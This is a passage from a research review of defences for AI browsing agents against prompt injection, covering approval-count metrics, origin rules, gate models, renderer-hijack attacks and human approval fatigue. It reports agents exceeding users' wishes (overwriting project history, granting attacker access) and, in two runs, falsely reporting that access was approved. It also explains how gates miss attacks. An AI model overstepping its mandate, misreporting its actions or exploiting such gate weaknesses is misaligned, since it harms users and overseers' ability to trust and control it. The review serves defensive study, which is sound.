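Kolluri and colleagues propose a measure that includes this cost. If *n* is the number of tasks and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the number of approvals that task *i* needs, the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals is

TCR@*k* = |{*i* : task *i* is completed and *v<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *k*}| / *n*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking the user for approval, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when it can ask any number of times. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made strict defences look worse than they are by comparing the TCR@0 of a defended agent with the TCR@∞ of an undefended one. Many products already ask the user before serious actions, so a defence that can prove some of those actions safe reduces how often they need to ask.

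Zverev and colleagues used this measure to compare defences under equal security guarantees, making the other systems ask for approval wherever SPIDES's guarantees required it. An agent with SOPGuard, for example, had to ask before taking any consequential action or sending data out while untrusted or private content was in its context. With a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or the original content masking with every model. It also generally did best when the limit was low. The order of the averages, 1.84 and 0.22, therefore reflects how much each system protects more than how efficiently it asks for approval.

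Eight approvals is a generous limit for a single errand, and all of these results assume a user who never approves an attack.

### Planning for fewer approvals

Many approvals are avoidable. In most systems of this kind, the model that plans the task has no access to the security rules, so it may read untrusted text early and then need permission for everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that plans around the rules, using information about which tools need a trusted context and which data is untrusted. Before revealing hidden text, it has to give a reason and list the actions it plans to take next.

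Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action. With the to-do list, the user confirms once that the email is genuine, and the agent then does all ten jobs without needing ten separate approvals. If no serious action will follow, Prudentia can read the text without asking. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent determined that it only had to report what it found, so it read the calendar entries and the email without asking the user.

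The table shows the results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The last column gives the total number of approvals over all completed tasks, averaged over repeated runs.

| Agent | No approvals | At most one | Any number | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every serious action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Adds labels and asks only if a rule fails | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
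| Fides, which also hides untrusted text | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as Fides and completed about as many tasks. But the gain depends on the model, and with the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than Fides (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approvals. Planning also adds steps. With o4-mini, banking tasks averaged 7.9 steps with Prudentia and 3.4 with Fides.

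AgentDojo's tools have known effects, such as sending an email. The effect of a click is harder to predict, so a browsing agent has to treat more of its actions as serious. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, which uses a browser, and Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack. But the user's tasks in WASP were to comment on a post or upvote it, on one site, and the agent could do both without reading untrusted text. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of planning on tasks that span several websites. SPIDES asks about actions and not about text, so endorsement might lower its average of 1.84.

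Endorsement also removes more protection than a single approval does. If the user overlooks a hostile line in the to-do list, the agent can act on it without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues rejected a similar one-time permission to release private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and why.

### Is it necessary to block every crossing?

These results also give some support to the second half of Zverev and colleagues' claim, that restoring the same-origin policy for agents isn't necessary. Many transfers between origins are clearly legitimate, but a safe system might still have to interfere with some of them. The stronger evidence is that SPIDES let the product name cross origins without approval in most runs and still stopped every attack in MicroNet, including the 30 that crossed origins. At least under those conditions, blocking every crossing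 or requiring approval for it would have added no protection against injection.

MicroNet's trusted sites had correct labels, but a real shop might forget to label the user's delivery address. SPIDES would then treat the address as public, and an injection could lead the agent to type it into an attacker's form. SOPGuard doesn't rely on the shop's labels and would normally ask before the agent wrote the address on another site. It would also ask before the agent made the same transfer by mistake, without an injection. SPIDES would allow that mistaken transfer even if the address were labeled correctly.

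The claim therefore holds for websites that label their private data. Many sites don't, and there a difference in origin is one of the few warning signs a browser has, so ignoring it would be risky. A browser could rely on labels where they exist and ask the user about transfers of text from unlabelled pages. The user would still have to answer some needless questions, but fewer as more sites added labels.

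## Can the parts that enforce the boundary be trusted?

An origin rule protects the user only if the software applies it correctly and the people and models involved make good decisions. Every design described so far relies on the browser to keep web pages away from the agent's software and on code to check the agent's actions. Most also rely on a model, a website or a person.

| Design | What a model does | What websites do | What a person does |
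|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile | Nothing | Nothing | Chooses where to log in |
| Trail of Bits' rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed list of domains | Nothing | Nothing | Writes the list |
| Agent Origin Sets | Judges which origins are relevant | Nothing | Confirms sensitive sites and payments |
| CELLMATE | Picks the policies for the task | Describe what each request does | Confirms the policies |
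| SOPGuard | Traces text to its sources | Nothing | Approves transfers |
| SPIDES | Decides where to send data until it reads untrusted text | Label their content | Lists trusted sites and approves exceptions |
| Authority envelope | Nothing | Check each request against the task | States the task precisely |

### The browser's processes

Chrome runs each site in its own "renderer" process, so an attacker who takes over one renderer can't reach other sites without a second flaw. Such takeovers are a realistic threat. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) counts 295 published vulnerabilities in Chrome from 2023 to 2025. On average, at least one every two months let an attacker run code of their choice in a renderer.

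With an agent, an attacker may not need the second flaw. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions, one of which has 6 million users. In the usual design, a background process receives the user's instructions and contacts the model, while scripts in the renderers read pages and report back by message. The researchers assumed that the agent visits the attacker's page, which exploits a browser flaw to take over the renderer showing it. The attacker could then impersonate a trusted part of the agent to give it a new task, or read what the agent had stored. The second attack worked on all nine products. The first worked on all but WebPilot, which escaped only because it does little besides summarise pages.

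Lee and colleagues identify two root causes. The background software acted on any message that contained a task, without checking which part of the system had sent it. Many websites make the same mistake with `postMessage`. The products also kept chat histories, account keys and other private data in storage that every renderer could reach. The paper gives four guidelines:

1. Accept tasks only from the panel where the user types. The browser attaches the sender's origin to each message from its own records, which a hijacked renderer can't alter.
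2. Close the agent's storage to renderers, and have the background process release only items on an approved list.
3. Keep that list as short as possible, and do sensitive work in the background process.
4. Protect the user's instructions from page text, by hiding pages from the model that plans the task and having another model check each action.

A forged task, which reaches the agent as if it were the user's request, could do more damage to an isolation scheme than an ordinary injection. Chrome's gate, CELLMATE and the authority envelope all base the agent's permissions on the user's request, so they would presumably grant a forged task whatever permissions it needed. A list of domains that an administrator had fixed in advance would still restrict the agent.

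The demonstrations used known flaws in an old version of Chromium, so they don't show that an up-to-date browser is vulnerable. The researchers also left out closed-source browsers, which are harder to analyse. But the mistakes are easy to repeat. After BrowserOS received the report and changed its design, the researchers found that a similar attack still worked, this time without exploiting a flaw in the browser.

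### Labels and lists of trusted sites

SPIDES depends on the user's list of trusted sites and on the labels those sites supply. Zverev and colleagues explain that if the list omits the user's bank, SPIDES treats the account page as public and the bank's buttons as unable to act under the user's account. An agent that had read a hostile comment might then press "transfer" without asking. If the list includes a fraudulent site, that site's owner can label an injection as trusted.

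Correct labels can also become wrong when a tool converts the page into text for the model. The tool often merges several elements into one line, so a simple conversion would give a stranger's words the label of the text around them. Zverev and colleagues had to modify the tool to record a label for every byte. A mistake in this step could break the guarantee without anyone noticing, although a careful reader of the code could find it.

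### Models that decide what is allowed

The User Alignment Critic, like Chrome's gate, is shielded from web content. According to Parker, it receives only metadata about each proposed action. Google has published no error rates for either model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how robust the judgement of relevance is to malicious input.

The best evidence on shielded gates comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a Claude model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds files, web pages and other tool results because they might contain an injection, and the agent's explanations because a misled agent could argue persuasively for a bad action.

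The gate blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat one earlier approval as covering a later action. A gate for origins must make similar judgements whenever the user's request is vague. Anthropic warns users in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the gate may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or the gate lacks context.

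Shielding also hides where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the gate can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. On the web, a gate that reads no pages couldn't tell whether an account number came from the user's bank or from a stranger's comment. An origin label could help, because ordinary code can pass the value's source to the gate without passing along the page itself.

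Dividing the work among several agents causes another error. A gate that checks only a subagent treats the coordinating agent's instruction as the user's own message, so everything the subagent does seems authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the instruction when the coordinator issues it.

The guardrail in the fourth guideline of Lee and colleagues is less well shielded, because it reads the page-reading model's reason for its next action as well as the user's request, the plan and past actions. In tests on 100 tasks, the attack success rate in BrowserOS fell from 89 percent to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 20 to 14 percent. Hiding pages from the planner stopped 85 of the attacks, and the guardrail stopped the other 15. Each attack only tried to make the agent open one web address, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that look more like part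 of the user's task.

Models that assign labels in advance make mistakes too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort agents' tools by what they can do, such as deleting or spending. In a simulation where the user forbade one category at a time, the model's labels let through 14 percent of the tools the rule should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about most of its errors.

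### When two models fail together

Google built the critic with Gemini, as it did the planner, and Anthropic has one Claude model check another. A gate helps most if it catches the cases in which the agent is fooled. Let *A* be the event that an attack fools the agent, and *G* the event that the gate lets the resulting action through. The probability that the attack gets past both is

Pr(*A* and *G*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*G* | *A*).

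If the agent and the gate each fail 5 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the attack succeeds 0.25 percent of the time. If the gate fails whenever the agent does, the attack succeeds 5 percent of the time and the gate adds no protection. Two models from one family probably share much of their training and may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Hiding the page from the gate removes one common cause of failure, but both models still interpret the same request.

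No one appears to have published a measurement of Pr(*G* | *A*) for a browsing agent. Anthropic concedes that an injection that hijacks its agent might get past the gate too, so the company also scans content before the agent reads it.

Published tests show that attacks carry over from one model to another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which tuned injections against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on other models. Without safeguards, the injections succeeded 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 0.1 percent of the time against newer Claude models. A gate from another company can therefore share the agent's weakness, and a newer model from the same family may not have it. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models with Anthropic's gate switched on, but so few had succeeded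 without it that this is weak evidence that the gate works.

### People who approve

Many designs leave the hardest decisions to the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from before AI agents that gives reason to doubt this approach. Studies of Android permissions found that users paid limited attention to them and had a limited understanding of them. Studies of browser warnings found that a warning's design affects how people respond, and that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

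Anthropic tested how well people review a coding agent's requests. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's gate blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

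Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making the gate the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. A terminal command is also harder to read than a request to buy something. Still, the gap is very large, and a person would have added little as a second check after the gate. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the gate missed, or about 5 percent.

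Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions and read its requests in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, though there was no attacker. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of the seven. In another group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It correctly referred all seven, and the participants approved 46 percent of them.

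Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might well have wanted. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32 and 40 percent, which is still high for actions nobody had requested.

Setting rules in advance didn't help. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions that reached them. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. But the result gives little reason to expect users to keep an accurate list of trusted sites.

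People describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 software practitioners, 47.7 percent said they read agents' requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approve by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. Over half said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, which a browsing agent often needs.

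Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the effect of the action clear.

The tests of SPIDES by Zverev and colleagues assume a user who always recognises an attack. A real user would presumably let some attacks through. However, SPIDES hides most hostile text before it asks the user anything, and an extended version of content masking blocked every attack in the same tests without involving the user. The user's judgement matters mainly when the agent has to reveal hidden text to finish a task. SPIDES's protection is therefore weakest in the tasks for which extended masking is too strict.

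The number of requests also matters. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, a user would see 50 requests in about 27 tasks. Spread over a week, 50 requests might not tire users the way they did in one session. There appears to be no published study of how well people judge the requests that SPIDES or SOPGuard would show them.

### Agents that approve for the user

Websites use consent screens to ask a person for a decision, but a browsing agent can press the button instead. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, agents granted access or redirected billing events even though they already had the equivalent of an origin list. The browser could visit only the origins that belonged to each scenario, but this didn't stop the attacks because the consent and settings pages were on those origins.

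A good gate might have left the consent page off its list, since the user had asked only for a summary. The other scenario is harder because the user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, which required the settings page. A list that included that page would also have let the agent register the attacker's address.

Once a service has granted access to an outside application, the application contacts the service from its own servers, so the damage continues outside the browser, where its origin rules don't apply. Closing the agent or clearing its memory wouldn't withdraw the access. An origin list can help only before access is granted, by stopping the agent from reaching the consent page.

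Users also can't rely on the agent to report access decisions accurately. In two of the 53 runs in which the service refused access, the agent's final answer said that access had been approved.

### The case for limits in code

Despite these failures, a limit enforced in code is still different from a safeguard that relies on another model. The authority envelope in Hossen's study held in every attack run, even though the agents were still fooled. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry most about cases where security depends on a model's training, because attackers and developers keep adapting to each other.

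Although Lee and colleagues found serious flaws, their work supports Parker's argument that outsiders can audit limits in browser code. They could trace each flaw to a missing check and correct it with a few lines of code. Anthropic also found the cause of most of its gate's misses, but reports that every fix it tried in the gate's instructions would "cost more than it gains". After a test by Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the gate's miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks from 12 to 7 percent. This is useful progress, but a determined attacker can keep looking for attacks that the gate still misses.

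An audit can establish that a browser obeys its list of origins, but not that the list is right when a model or a tired user has chosen it. To judge the list, a reviewer would need to know how often the model or the user gets it wrong.
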